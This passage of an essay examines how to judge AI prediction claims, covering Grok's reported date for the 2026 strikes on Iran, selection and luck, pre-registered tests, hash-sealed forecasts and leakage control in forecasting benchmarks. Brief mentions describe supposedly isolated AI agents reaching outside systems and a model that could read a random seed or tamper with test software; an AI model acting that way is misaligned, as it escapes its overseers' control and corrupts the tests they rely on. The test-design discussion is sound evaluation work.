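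Whenever f changes smoothly with p, at least one forecast is accurate in this sense, and there may be several. If depositors ignore small risks and panic at large ones, both 2% and 95% could be accurate forecasts for the same bank, and the forecaster's choice between them would decide what happens. If f jumps, there may be no accurate forecast, as with the lamp that lights only when a device predicts that it will stay dark.

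Predictions can also prevent the events they describe. If the factory's manager reads that a fire will break out on Thursday and keeps the ovens off that day, there may be no fire. The prediction then counts as a miss, even if the factory would have burned without it. A system can therefore have a worse record when people act on its warnings than when they ignore them.

The system's output may have an effect without a human reading it. A model that can use tools may send messages, place orders or change settings on other machines. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that supposedly isolated AI agents had reached outside systems. In the fire case, sealing the answer in an envelope would stop an arsonist from reading it, but it would not stop traffic over an unnoticed network connection. Investigators should therefore examine what left the server before the fire as well as what entered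 it.

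## Luck, selection and hindsight

Recording a prediction before the event rules out most of the leaks that spoil backtests, but not luck. Grok's predicted date for the strikes on Iran is a good case for estimating how much luck can explain. A newspaper printed the date three days in advance, along with three other chatbots' answers.

### Four chatbots and one date

On 25 February 2026, The Jerusalem Post reported that it had asked Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT to "tell me exactly what day the US will attack Iran". It then repeatedly pressed each for a narrower answer. The newspaper presented this as a test of how chatbots respond to pressure and said it was not predicting an attack.

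| Model | First answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Refused to name a date | 7 or 8 March |
| Gemini | A list of diplomatic events to watch | Between the evenings of 4 and 6 March |
| Grok | 28 February | 28 February |
| ChatGPT | 1 March | 3 March |

Claude first replied that nobody could know the date and that any specific day would be made up. When prompted further, it put the odds of a limited strike at 40% to 45%, then named a weekend. The newspaper observed that the answers became more specific the harder it pushed, although the situation itself had become no clearer. By the data processing inequality, pressing a model for a date adds no information about the date unless the questioner supplies some.

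The models had plenty of public information. On 19 February Trump had given Iran about 10 to 15 days to make a deal, which would end between 1 and 6 March. American and Iranian negotiators were to meet in Geneva on Thursday 26 February, and the US secretary of state planned to visit Israel on the 28th. But a senior US official had told Reuters that not all American forces would be in place until mid-March. Grok's answer was a limited US strike on Saturday 28 February if the Geneva talks failed.

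The United States and Israel attacked that Saturday. According to The Jerusalem Post's follow-up article, the claim that Grok had predicted the date spread online within minutes. Dataconomy reports that Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, called prediction the best measure of intelligence.

The newspaper published the answers on 25 February, before the attack, so nobody could have adjusted them afterwards, and the models could not have used reports of it. The OECD's *AI Models Pressured to Predict US Strike Date on Iran*, a database entry from the same day, also treats the attack as hypothetical. But early publication does not rule out a leak from the people planning the attack.

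### How the planners chose the date

Reports disagree about whether a strike date had been set by 25 February and so could have leaked. An Israeli defence official told Reuters that planners had set the date weeks in advance, but a later article in The Jerusalem Post disputes that a joint attack was certain so early. Axios' *U.S. and Israel delayed original Iran strike by a week, officials say* (2026) reports that the two countries had first planned to strike on Saturday 21 February but postponed the attack, partly because of bad weather. One of the targets was a meeting that senior Iranian officials held every Saturday.

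Axios' *The Trump-Netanyahu call that changed the Middle East* (2026) says that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, telephoned Trump on 23 February and told him that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his top advisers would meet in Tehran that Saturday morning. Trump gave the final order at 3:38 p.m. Washington time on Friday the 27th, about eleven hours before the bombs fell. According to The JC, a British newspaper, the two leaders settled the timing by telephone on the 26th. Reuters, in a report carried by The News International, also describes a call less than 48 hours before the attack, and says Trump had by then approved an operation in principle but not decided when it would happen.

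On the day the newspaper published Grok's answer, there was probably a plan for that Saturday but no final order. Even someone who had read the plan could not have been sure of the date, since the plan for the previous Saturday had fallen through. None of these reports describes a way for information to have passed from the planners to Grok.

The Algemeiner's *Israel and US Used Anthropic’s Claude and CIA Intelligence* relays a Wall Street Journal story that the US military used Claude, a different chatbot, in the attack. The military's Central Command would not confirm the use of any specific system. Military use of a model does not put military data into the public version, and the Claude that the newspaper questioned named the wrong weekend.

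Some traders may have had inside information. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that six newly created Polymarket accounts made about $1.2 million by betting in the hours before the attack that it would come by 28 February. A chatbot that searched the web that night could have picked up the effect of those bets on the price, but Grok had given its answer several days earlier.

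### The odds of a hit

Together, the four models named eight of the nine days from 28 February to 8 March, all except 2 March. Suppose that the attack was certain to come on one of those nine days, each equally likely, and that a system that knew the date would always name it. If someone had singled out Grok beforehand, its chance of naming the right day by luck would have been 1 in 9. The likelihood ratio between knowledge and luck is then 9 to 1. An assessor who had put the chance that Grok knew the date at 1 in 1,000 should now put it at slightly less than 1 in 100.

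But nobody had singled out Grok beforehand. If the attack had come on 7 March, people would presumably have celebrated Claude instead. The chance that at least one of the four would be right by luck alone was 8 in 9, so the ratio for a hit by any of them is only 9 to 8, which would hardly change anyone's mind.

The ratio of 9 to 8 arguably understates the evidence for Grok, because it ignores that Grok named a single day while Gemini's answer covered three. Suppose exactly one of the four models could predict the date with certainty, and each was equally likely to be that one. Given their answers, the attack would then come on 28 February only if that model was Grok, which has a probability of 1/4. The probability by luck is 1/9, so the ratio is 9 to 4, which is stronger but still weak evidence. Grok's second answer adds little, because it relied on the same public clues as the first and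 probably came from a closely related model.

The nine days were probably not equally likely. If the planners would only strike on a Saturday, the attack had to come on 28 February or 7 March, and the ratio for Grok alone falls to 2 to 1. In that case, one of the four models was certain to be right, because Claude had named the other Saturday.

Dropping the assumption that an attack was certain has the opposite effect. bne IntelliNews' *Polymarket traders put chance of US strike on Iran in 24 hours* (2026) gives the market's odds on 23 February as 9% for an attack by the 26th and 13% for one by the 27th, which leaves 4% for the 27th itself. If traders gave each of the next nine days about the same 4% chance, the ratio for Grok alone is 25 to 1. For any of the four models it is about 3 to 1, because their eight days together had a 32% chance. The strength of the evidence about Grok therefore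 depends heavily on the assumptions, but under each of them, counting the other three models makes it much weaker.

Whether the prediction succeeded also depends on what counts as a hit. Grok predicted a *limited* US strike, but the US and Israel launched a joint attack that killed Khamenei and began a war. A judge who insisted on the word "limited" would have recorded a miss. The prediction was also conditional on the talks failing. If they had succeeded and no attack had come, Grok's defenders could have said the prediction had not been tested.

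Hindsight makes the date look more obvious than it was. Someone who knows the outcome will notice that 28 February was the first Saturday after the talks, and may forget the official who did not expect the forces to be ready until mid-March.

### Many attempts and few reports

The newspaper published all four models' answers, so it is possible to count the misses. Most stories about successful predictions come without such a count. If each attempt succeeds by luck with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

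1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 in 9 chance of success, twenty attempts produce at least one hit about 91% of the time. Much less likely hits also become common with enough attempts. A guess at the day the furniture factory will burn has about a 1 in 3,650 chance of being right. If 10,000 people each asked a chatbot about a different factory with the same fire record, the chance of at least one correct day would be about 94%.

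Attempts can be hard to count because a single conversation may contain several. ChatGPT named 1 March and then 3 March, and someone retelling the story could have used either. It also gave a danger period lasting until 6 March, which would have covered the one day that none of the models named. 3 March in the United States might already be 4 March in Israel, so a generous judge could have accepted an attack on either date.

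Misses also tend to disappear. Suppose that users post every hit but only a fraction r of the misses. The share of hits among the predictions that other people see is then

p / (p + r(1 − p))

If a chatbot's predictions are right 1 time in 9, and people post every hit but only one miss in a hundred, about 93% of the posted predictions are correct. Each post can be accurate, with a genuine screenshot and date, and readers will still badly overestimate how often the chatbot is right.

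The follow-up article suggests that Grok's correct prediction spread quickly partly because Grok is built into X, Musk's social network, where people who share breaking news already gather. Grok also made mistakes about the same war. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content* reports that when users asked Grok about videos of a 28 February strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, it replied that they showed a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan.

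### The split mailing

An old swindle shows how selection can produce what looks like a perfect record. The sender writes to 10,240 people, telling half of them that a share price will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. A week later the sender drops the 5,120 people who received the wrong prediction, splits the rest in half and writes again. After ten weeks, ten people have received ten correct predictions in a row, and the sender offers to sell them the eleventh.

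A recipient who considers only skill and luck will be impressed, since a guesser gets ten such predictions right 1 time in 1,024. Any particular recipient of the swindler's letters also had only 1 chance in 1,024 of ending up among the last ten, so ten correct letters are 1,024 times as likely if the sender has real foresight as if the sender is a swindler. The recipient should still refuse to pay, because such foresight is so rare. If swindlers of this kind are a million times as common as people who can call the market every week, the odds after ten letters are still about 1,000 to 1 that the sender is a swindler.

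Someone who hears that a stranger received ten correct letters has even less evidence of foresight. The swindle always produces such a stranger, so the story is equally probable under the swindle and under perfect foresight, which makes the likelihood ratio 1. People who learned of Grok's prediction from a popular post were in much the same position, because the post would not have reached them if the date had been wrong.

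The same thing can happen without a swindler. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so people who ask the same question may receive different dates, and the few who received the right one can show a screenshot of it. Similarly, if 1,024 developers each build a program that answers ten yes-or-no questions at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one program will get all ten right, and its developer may honestly believe that it works.

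The recipient of the letters can expose the swindle by finding people the sender dropped. Waiting also works, because the eleventh letter will be wrong half the time.

### From $35 to $1.94 million

Betting markets keep better records than social networks, but a single trader's profit raises the same problem. The Hindustan Times reported that a developer of the forecasting system Preseen had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the betting exchange Kalshi, the sixth-best return in the exchange's history. Agarwal (2026) names him as Theo Summer in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*. Agarwal's firm has invested in Preseen, so he has a financial interest in the story.

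The money grew by a factor of about 55,000. If every bet is at fair odds, no strategy has more than 1 chance in 55,000 of doing this, because a trader's average final wealth cannot exceed the $35 they started with. This is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because many people trade. Jia and Sun (2026) counted 1,541,104 accounts on Polymarket in *Beyond Profit Rankings*. If that many people each started with $35 and repeatedly staked everything at fair odds, about 28 on average would reach $1.94 million by luck. Very few people bet so recklessly, so the real number of lucky fortunes must be much lower. But any that exist would probably appear on a list of the best returns in an exchange's history.

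Separating skill from luck would require the full list of bets, with the price and stake of each. Sixteen doublings in a row would turn $35 into more than $1.94 million, and a guesser would manage that 1 time in 65,536. A trader who staked a tenth of their money on each of 1,000 even-odds bets would have to win 580 of them to reach the same amount, which a guesser would do only about once in four million tries. The second record would be much better evidence of skill, although the profit is nearly the same.

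The bets would also have to be on different events. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that everyone who bought contracts on a Trump victory in 2024 made a profit, even if they had paid too much. A hundred winning bets on one election are closer to one success than to a hundred. Jia and Sun measured this effect in simulated markets. When their tests treated related events as independent, 12.5% to 39.4% of the traders identified as skilled had no skill. When the tests grouped the events correctly, the figure was 0.4% to 0.6%.

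Even with a proper statistical test, researchers have to allow for the number of traders. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) summarises a study by Gomez-Cram and colleagues that classified 3.14% of accounts as skilled winners and 29.0% as lucky ones. An account counted as skilled if luck would produce such good results less than 5% of the time. But up to 5% of traders with no skill would also pass. Some of the 3.14% may well be skilled, especially since accounts with only a few bets can hardly ever pass. To find out which, researchers would have to check whether the same accounts keep winning.

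A reader would also want to know whether Summer had other accounts that lost money, whether he added to the $35 later, and which bets the AI chose. AI forecasts, human judgement, quick trades on price differences and inside information can all make money.

Some independent evidence suggests that his forecasting system works. According to Agarwal, it came first out of 164 in a Metaculus tournament for AI systems in autumn 2025 and third out of 1,283 in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, then won another contest against human forecasters. Metaculus scores entrants by fixed rules, so they cannot hide their worst forecasts. However, an investor chose which results to list, and the system did not finish in the top five of the next Metaculus Cup. The results make it plausible that skill contributed to the profit on Kalshi, but they don't show how much of the $1.94 million came from skill and how much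 from luck.

### Random numbers and world events

Roger Nelson started the Global Consciousness Project in 1998 to test whether the output of hardware random number generators changes when an event holds the attention of huge numbers of people. The generators were placed around the world and had no known way of receiving data about those events. The project's best-known claims concern the attacks of 11 September 2001.

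At that time the network had a little under 40 generators. Each produced 200 random bits a second, the equivalent of 200 coin tosses, and counted the ones. The expected count is 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. For each second, the project's main test turns every generator's deviation into a standard score z and combines them as

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / √n

It then squares each second's Z and adds up the squares over the event. With purely random data, each square averages 1, so a total well above the number of seconds suggests that something disturbed the generators.

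Nelson chose a period of 15,000 seconds, from ten minutes before the first crash to four hours after it. The result had a p-value of 0.035, which corresponds to a total only about 2% above 15,000.

May and Spottiswoode, in *Global Consciousness Project*, reproduced the figure and found that it depended on the choice of four hours. Nelson had registered the period on 12 September, after a preliminary look at the data. He said this look had not influenced him, because he was following the precedent of the 1998 bombings of American embassies in Africa, but in that case the period had ended after three hours. With three hours, the result for 11 September would not have been significant, and it stayed significant for only about half an hour around the four-hour mark. May and Spottiswoode also calculated that random data have roughly a 50% chance of crossing the 5% threshold at some moment in such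 a period, so someone free to choose the end point could find a "significant" result about half the time.

Radin (2002), in *Exploring Relationships Between Random Physical Events and Mass Human Attention*, reported something closer to a prediction. He smoothed the data with a six-hour moving window, and the resulting curve peaked more than an hour before the first aircraft hit. It then dropped further within eight hours than on any other day of 2001. May and Spottiswoode traced the peak to a fluctuation at around 5:30 a.m., and it largely disappeared when they used a three-hour window. The time of a peak in a six-hour average also depends on whether one plots each value at the start, middle or end of its window. The project's website had put the peak of a six-hour curve at 9:10, after the first crash.

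Nobody had used the curve to warn of an attack that morning. Nobody could have learned from it what would happen or where, and nobody knew which peak to look for until after the attacks.

Scargle (2002), in *Was There Evidence of Global Consciousness on September 11, 2001?*, criticises the method more generally. Running totals and overlapping averages carry old fluctuations forward, so they create smooth shapes that look meaningful even when the numbers are random. He also argues that the project's registered predictions left too many choices open, and that a proper prediction would be complete enough for a computer program to test without human decisions.

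Radin defends the project using a different measure, the correlation between generators. He varied the window from 5 minutes to 12 hours and found 11 September unusual with every window longer than 10 minutes. To answer the charge that the project picked convenient events, he used a list of 394 news events from an independent website. The generators were more strongly correlated on the 250 days with listed events than on the other 115 days of the year (p = 0.011). He also reports that by May 2002 the project had formally tested 104 events, with a combined p-value below 0.0000003.

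The independent list is a good answer to the complaint about choosing events. But Radin describes his own analyses as exploratory, and by then he had already examined the year's data and could choose among several measures. The combined figure is harder to dismiss, because one lucky window cannot explain it. However, if the 104 events count equally, it requires an average shift of only about half a standard deviation per event. Small choices about when an event starts and ends could produce such a shift if people made them after seeing any of the data. The analysis of 11 September doesn't show that they did so for the other events.

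May and Spottiswoode, who had published parapsychological research themselves, also considered whether analysts might use psychic ability to choose the windows that give significant results. Peter Bancel, a former analyst for the project, came to a related conclusion in 2017, that the data did not support global consciousness but were consistent with what he called "goal-oriented psi". On either view, the result would depend on the people running the experiment, as it would if they had chosen favourable windows by ordinary means.

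## How to test a claimed ability

People who test an AI system can avoid disputes like the one over Nelson's four-hour window by making every such choice before the first target event.

Suppose the server's operator claims that the model can predict factory fires in general. One more correct date would be weak evidence, so the testers need many events for which they know how often a guesser would be right. They could pair up a city's factories that have similar fire records and ask the model which factory in each pair will have a serious fire first. A guesser will be right about half the time.

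### Fixing the rules in advance

The testers first write down what counts as a fire and what counts as a hit. They might rely on the fire brigade's public log, ignore fires below a stated amount of damage, and cancel a trial if both factories burn on the same day. They also need to know when an outcome could first have become public, which may be earlier than its official date. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for testing forecasters on past events. One of its questions concerned a race in Monaco. A report of the race appeared the day before the result's recorded date, so the rules allowed the models to read it.

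The testers also set the number of trials, or a rule for stopping, and decide how to treat missing answers. Ma and colleagues gave no points for refusals, which prevents a system from improving its record by answering only easy questions. Asking the same question again does not add a trial. When Ma and colleagues asked each question three times, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same wrong answer all three times on 18% of the questions.

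Next, the testers freeze the system by saving the model's weights, the system prompt, the surrounding software and the settings. A setting can matter as much as the choice of model. In the same tests, GPT-5.4 scored 6.3 points higher on a 100-point scale with its reasoning effort on "high" than on the default. Outsiders cannot freeze a model that runs on a company's computers, so they can only ask for a dated version and trust the company not to alter it.

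The testers then list every input, including the training data, the prompt, files, the clock, network connections, other programs on the machine and the people who type the questions, and block those the claim excludes. A program should submit the questions, because a person who knows something about the factories could give hints without meaning to, as Clever Hans's questioners did. The testers should also record any data that leaves the machine. They can't remove anything from the training data, but they can limit the questions to events that happen after the model's release.

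### Sealing a prediction

A prediction must be fixed before the event, but it should also stay secret so that nobody can act on it. Both are possible with a *cryptographic hash function*, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Anyone who runs it on the letters "abc" will get the same hash, which begins with ba7816bf. Changing a single letter produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a text from its hash except by trying one text after another.

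The testers can use it as follows:

1. A program writes a file containing the trial number, the question, the model's answer and a long random string.
2. The program computes the file's hash and publishes only the hash.
3. After the event, the testers publish the file.
4. Anyone can hash the file and compare the result with the published hash. If the two match, the file is the one that existed when the hash came out.

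The random string prevents people from guessing the answer. Without it, someone could hash the file with "factory A" as the answer, then with "factory B", and see which hash matched. With 128 random bits in the file, they would have to try about 10³⁸ strings for each answer.

A hash shows that the text has not changed, but not when someone wrote it. To establish the date, the testers need a timestamp from someone outside the test. A timestamping service can sign the hash together with the time, or the testers can publish the hash in a newspaper. The Jerusalem Post's article gave Grok's answer a reliable date in the same way, although anyone could read the answer before the attack.

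Sealing predictions does not prevent selective reporting, because a dishonest operator could seal both answers for each pair of factories and later open only the correct one, as in the split mailing. The testers should therefore publish the list of trials first, accept one hash per trial, and count every unopened hash as a miss.

### Choosing the competitors

The model needs to outscore a forecaster who knows the base rate, including any trend or seasonal pattern. The testers should also ask skilled human forecasters the same questions, give them the same information, and seal their answers at the same time. If the people do about as well as the model, ordinary inference is enough to explain its score. If the model does much better, it may be reasoning better from the same facts or using facts the people lack.

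The model must not see the human forecasts. Paleka and colleagues point to a question on the betting site Manifold Markets about whether an AI system would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasons since May 2023. A model that had read the site could match the human forecasters by copying them.

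The questions also have to be reasonably independent. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2023 who must answer many questions about American politics in 2025 and considers the 2024 presidential election a toss-up. The forecaster can pick a winner and answer every question as if that candidate will win. Half the time, this produces an excellent score from one lucky guess. Fires can also be connected, for instance by a heatwave or an arsonist. Pairing factories in the same city removes most of the effect of a heatwave, but an arsonist who targets one company's factories could still decide many trials at once.

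### How many trials are enough

Suppose the claim is that the model picks the right factory 60% of the time. A hit is then 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as probable under the claim as under guessing, and a miss is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as probable. If the trials are independent, the testers can multiply these ratios together as results come in. Measured in bits, each hit adds log₂ 1.2, or 0.263, and each miss subtracts 0.322. If the claim is true, the average gain per trial is

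0.6 × 0.263 − 0.4 × 0.322 ≈ 0.029 bits

A likelihood ratio of a million to one is about 19.9 bits (log₂ 1,000,000), so reaching it takes about 690 trials on average. Luck makes this number vary, and anything from about 450 to 950 would be unremarkable. A city with fifty factory fires a year would take nearly fourteen years to supply 690 trials, while ten such cities together would take about seventeen months.

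The number of trials depends very strongly on the size of the edge:

| Accuracy on even-odds questions | Average gain per trial | Average number of trials to reach a million to one |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0003 bits | 69,000 |
| 53% | 0.0026 bits | 7,700 |
| 55% | 0.0072 bits | 2,800 |
| 60% | 0.029 bits | 690 |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 110 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 40 |

The testers may check the ratio after every trial and stop as soon as it reaches a million. If the model is guessing, each trial multiplies the ratio by 1.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, so on average the ratio stays at 1. A guesser therefore has at most one chance in a million of ever reaching a million, however long the test runs. Checking a p-value after every trial does not limit the chance of a lucky pass in this way, as May and Spottiswoode's calculation for 11 September showed. The testers also need a rule for giving up,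 such as stopping after 2,000 trials.

The testers must choose the 60% before the test begins. A model that was right 55% of the time would make almost no progress on average in a test designed for 60%, because the loss from its misses would nearly cancel the gain from its hits. If the testers do not know what accuracy to expect, they can calculate the ratio for several accuracies and use the average. With four accuracies, averaging reduces the evidence by at most 2 bits compared with using the best of the four alone. A model that is right 60% of the time would need about 70 extra trials to make up 2 bits.

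This calculation compares the claimed ability only with luck. A model with hidden access to information about the targets could reach a million to one just as quickly, so the testers also need targets that help show where the model's information comes from.

### Three kinds of target

Most people want to predict *ordinary events*, such as fires, elections and share prices. These have many causes, some of which leave traces in public data. Success in predicting them therefore shows that the system has useful information and can use it, but not where the information came from. Good inference, a leak or both could produce the same score.

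An event can also depend on a *secret decision*. For example, a manager at a distant factory could decide each week whether to hold a fire drill in the morning or the afternoon, and tell nobody. A model might still predict the time from the manager's habits, as an analyst who knew that Iranian officials met on Saturdays could have guessed the day of the strikes. It might also get the answer from the manager's calendar or telephone. The testers can separate these explanations by having the manager toss a coin in private each week instead of choosing. Habits then have no effect, so continued success would suggest that the result of the toss is reaching the model.

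The strictest test asks the model to predict random bits that the testers draw from a physical source after sealing its answer. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, nothing in the model's data can carry information about these bits before the draw. If a model predicted 60% of them correctly over hundreds of trials, inference from its data would not explain the result. The testers would have to check for a biased device, an answer changed after the draw, a program that influenced the device, and fraud. They would have a result that known physics does not explain only if they could rule out all of these.

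The kind of random source also matters. Bem (2011) discusses this in *Feeling the Future*, which reports experiments on *precognition*, the supposed ability to perceive future events without inferring them. Many programs produce "random" numbers by applying a formula to a starting number called a seed. The seed fixes the whole sequence, so a successful guesser might have had access to something already stored in the computer. A physical source has no stored sequence to read, but a successful guesser might have influenced it. Bem had psychic versions of both possibilities in mind, but an AI system could use ordinary means, such as reading the seed from memory or tampering with the software that controls the physical source. Testers who use both kinds of source can see whether success depends on one of them.

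The three kinds of target are most informative when used together. If a model predicts the manager's coin toss when the manager tosses before sealing, but not when the manager tosses afterwards, information is probably leaking from the manager. If it predicts fires but neither kind of toss, it may just be good at predicting fires. Failing to predict random numbers is not evidence against that more modest claim, so the operator should say beforehand which kinds of target the claim covers.

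### Keeping later information out

Testers can keep information about an outcome away from a model in three main ways, and each has a different cost.

The first method is to train a new model only on old text. *DatedGPT* is a family of twelve models whose training data end in successive years from 2013 to 2024. The researchers sorted web pages by the date a crawler copied them, so later edits to a page could not add later news. Training each model on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) took about 2,000 hours of computing on A100 processors. To teach the models to follow instructions, the researchers had a modern language model turn each year's documents into questions and answers. The modern model could use only words from the source document and a list of connecting words such as pronouns and conjunctions. Its knowledge of later events might still have affected which facts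 it selected, but this would pass on much less later information than ordinary training does.

To measure the effect of later information, the researchers had the models rate 61,290 headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. When each model rated only headlines from the year after its data ended, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. The figure was 0.330 points when the 2024 model rated all the headlines. A larger family of dated models, called PIT, showed a similar increase, but the weaker ChronoGPT family showed no significant effect.

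The main drawback of this approach is that the models are weak. The *DatedGPT* models have 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. On MMLU, a broad exam with four choices per question, the 2024 version scored 23.7%, no better than guessing. If such a model fails to predict an event, testers can conclude little about what a stronger model could have inferred from the same text.

The second way, *masking*, hides later information from an existing model. OracleProto uses a question about a past event only if the model's stated cutoff comes before the last permitted search date. The model can then search only for pages dated before the day of the outcome. A second model reads each result and removes any that seem to contain later information. This second model never sees the question or the possible answers, so it cannot discard a page for favouring one answer.

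Ma and colleagues audited 10,000 results that had passed this filter. Another language model flagged 137 of them (1.37%) as containing facts from after the cutoff, and people confirmed all 137. People also checked 1,000 unflagged results and found no leaks. This suggests that leaks are rare among the unflagged results, but there could still be about thirty without it being surprising that the sample contained none.

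The 1.37% is a rate per search result, and the rate per question could be higher. A model could retrieve up to twenty results for a question. If about eight passed the filter and leaks were spread at random, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10%. Masking also depends on companies stating their cutoffs accurately. But it works with strong models and costs little. One run of all 300 questions cost $0.49 for GPT-OSS 120B and $64.74 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the testers could reuse the questions with any model whose cutoff was early enough.

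Another form of masking replaces live search with a stored copy of the web. *Backtesting with LLMs* describes how the forecasting company FutureSearch saves 10,000 to 20,000 pages for each question before the outcome is known and lets its models search only those pages. This keeps out later edits, but the company has to choose and store the pages in advance. Its first set of about 150 questions required about 1.5 million pages. Once new models have training cutoffs after the events, the company will need new questions.

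The third way is to ask about events that have not happened yet. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard, because no training set or search engine can contain news of the outcome. However, testers have to wait for the results. In August 2025, FutureSearch published forecasts for every company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. By May 2026, an imaginary portfolio based on the forecasts had gained 26.6%, while the index had gained 16.9%. Those nine months produced only one result for one portfolio, which FutureSearch reported itself. Live questions are also hard to reuse fairly, since a model tested next year will find different pages when it searches.

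Developers who want to compare many models quickly will usually need masking. A claim that a model can predict fires without data is surprising enough to justify waiting for live questions to resolve.

### Removing and planting information

When a model does well, testers can look for where it got its information by removing one suspected source at a time. In the fire case, they could delete the oven schedules and run the frozen model again on the same questions, sealing both sets of answers. If its accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, the schedules were probably the source. If the testers have to use different questions for each run, they would need nearly 400 trials per run for an 80% chance of detecting this fall at the 5% significance level. If accuracy does not fall, the schedules may still have mattered, because another file could contain the same dates.

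Ma and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with search results. Four models answered the same 300 questions under three conditions:

| Model | No search | Search with date limit and filter | Search with date limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 |

Filtered search improved scores by 11 to 19 points on a 100-point scale, so the models were using what they found. Removing the filter added another 13 to 16 points. This is more than the 11-point gap between the best and worst of all 27 model configurations in the main test, so a careless date limit could make a weak model look better than a strong one. Only part of the second increase came from leaks, because the filter kept just 40% to 43% of the results and also discarded harmless material such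 as schedules for future events.

Testers can also check their own audit by planting leaks. Before the auditors start, someone else hides twenty documents that reveal outcomes among the thousands of files on the server. If the auditors find only twelve, they have probably missed many real leaks too. Finding all twenty is only limited evidence that the audit is thorough, because an audit that misses one leak in seven would still find them all about 5% of the time. The planted documents also need to resemble real leaks, since a file called "results" is much easier to find than a link in the margin of an old article.

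Testers can also check the scoring by deliberately leaking the answers to some practice questions to the model. If its score does not rise, something is wrong with the test. They can also replace the model with a random number generator. If the generator scores above 50%, the procedure itself is producing hits.

### Bem's experiments and the attempts to repeat them

Psychologists have used most of these safeguards to test a claim that people can predict random events. In 2011, Daryl Bem reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. In the first, 100 students at Cornell University looked at two curtains on a computer screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the picture and its side only after each guess. The students found erotic pictures 53.1% of the time and other pictures 49.8% of the time. Bem also ran simulations in which a random number generator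 made the guesses, with hit rates between 49.5% and 50.4%.

Of the 1,560 trials with erotic pictures, 828 (53.1%) were hits. Even a hypothesis chosen afterwards to match that rate makes the result only about 19 times as probable as guessing does. But eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results, and their combined p-value was about 10⁻¹¹, which luck alone explains very poorly.

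Critics instead blamed flexible methods and unpublished failures. The article shows some room for flexibility. In the second experiment, Bem analysed the results from the first 100 participants before the experiment ended and used them to arrange the pictures for another 50. This does not prove that he stopped the experiment when the results were favourable, but readers cannot rule it out.

*Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023) describes the Transparent Psi Project, which repeated the first experiment under much stricter rules. Fifteen experts who favoured the psychic interpretation and fourteen who opposed it agreed on the design. The researchers set five stopping points, from 37,836 to 136,080 erotic trials, and could stop before the last one only if four statistical tests supported the same conclusion. Data went straight to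 a public website that recorded every change. Experimenters had to submit a video of a practice session, and outside auditors checked the software and the data.

The researchers also counted every completed trial, even if the participant left before the end. Otherwise, a participant who was doing badly could have removed misses from the record by quitting.

Kekecs and colleagues reached a conclusion at the first stopping point. In 37,836 trials, 2,115 participants guessed correctly 49.89% of the time, and the confidence interval for the true rate ran from 49.11% to 50.67%. This is strong evidence against a hit rate of 53.1%. The researchers acknowledge that the design could miss a very small effect, and that if the true rate were 50.2%, the study would more often than not have concluded there was no effect.

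Muhmenthaler, Dubravac and Meier (2022) repeated three of Bem's other experiments online with more than 2,000 participants and found no precognition either.

A larger project shows why even a success in a planned test needs repeating. *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025) reports three further studies of the curtain experiment, with 26,483 participants. The studies added trials in which a correct guess revealed no picture, and others in which a random generator replaced the participant, to check whether the procedure itself produced a bias.

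In the first study, participants guessed correctly 49.48% of the time, slightly less often than chance. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, so they designed a second study to test for it. In 127,000 trials the hit rate was 49.65%, with a p-value of 0.013, which appeared to confirm that people avoid the correct curtain. In the third study, with 217,800 trials, the hit rate was 50.07% and the effect was gone. Walleczek and colleagues consider a false positive the more plausible explanation for the second result. The likelihood ratio supports this explanation, because even the best-fitting hit rate makes the second result only about 22 times as probable as guessing does, far below a threshold of a million to one.

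### Ten years of earthquake forecasts

Seismologists have run live tests on a much larger scale. According to *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013), a working group formed in 2001 encouraged researchers to submit competing models instead of agreeing on one. In the first test, the models had to forecast earthquakes in California from 2006 to 2011 using only data from before 2006, so researchers couldn't adjust a model to fit the earthquakes it was supposed to predict.

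The project grew into the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international collaboration that keeps a record of the models, supplies the earthquake data and sets the scoring rules. Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues (2023) write that everyone must fix the forecasts, data and scoring methods with "zero degrees of freedom" before an evaluation begins. The *Preface to the Focus Section* (2018) reports that by 2018 CSEP was testing more than 400 models and model versions at four centres. Because an independent organisation holds the models, researchers cannot quietly revise one after an earthquake. Sealing each forecast with a hash serves much the same purpose.

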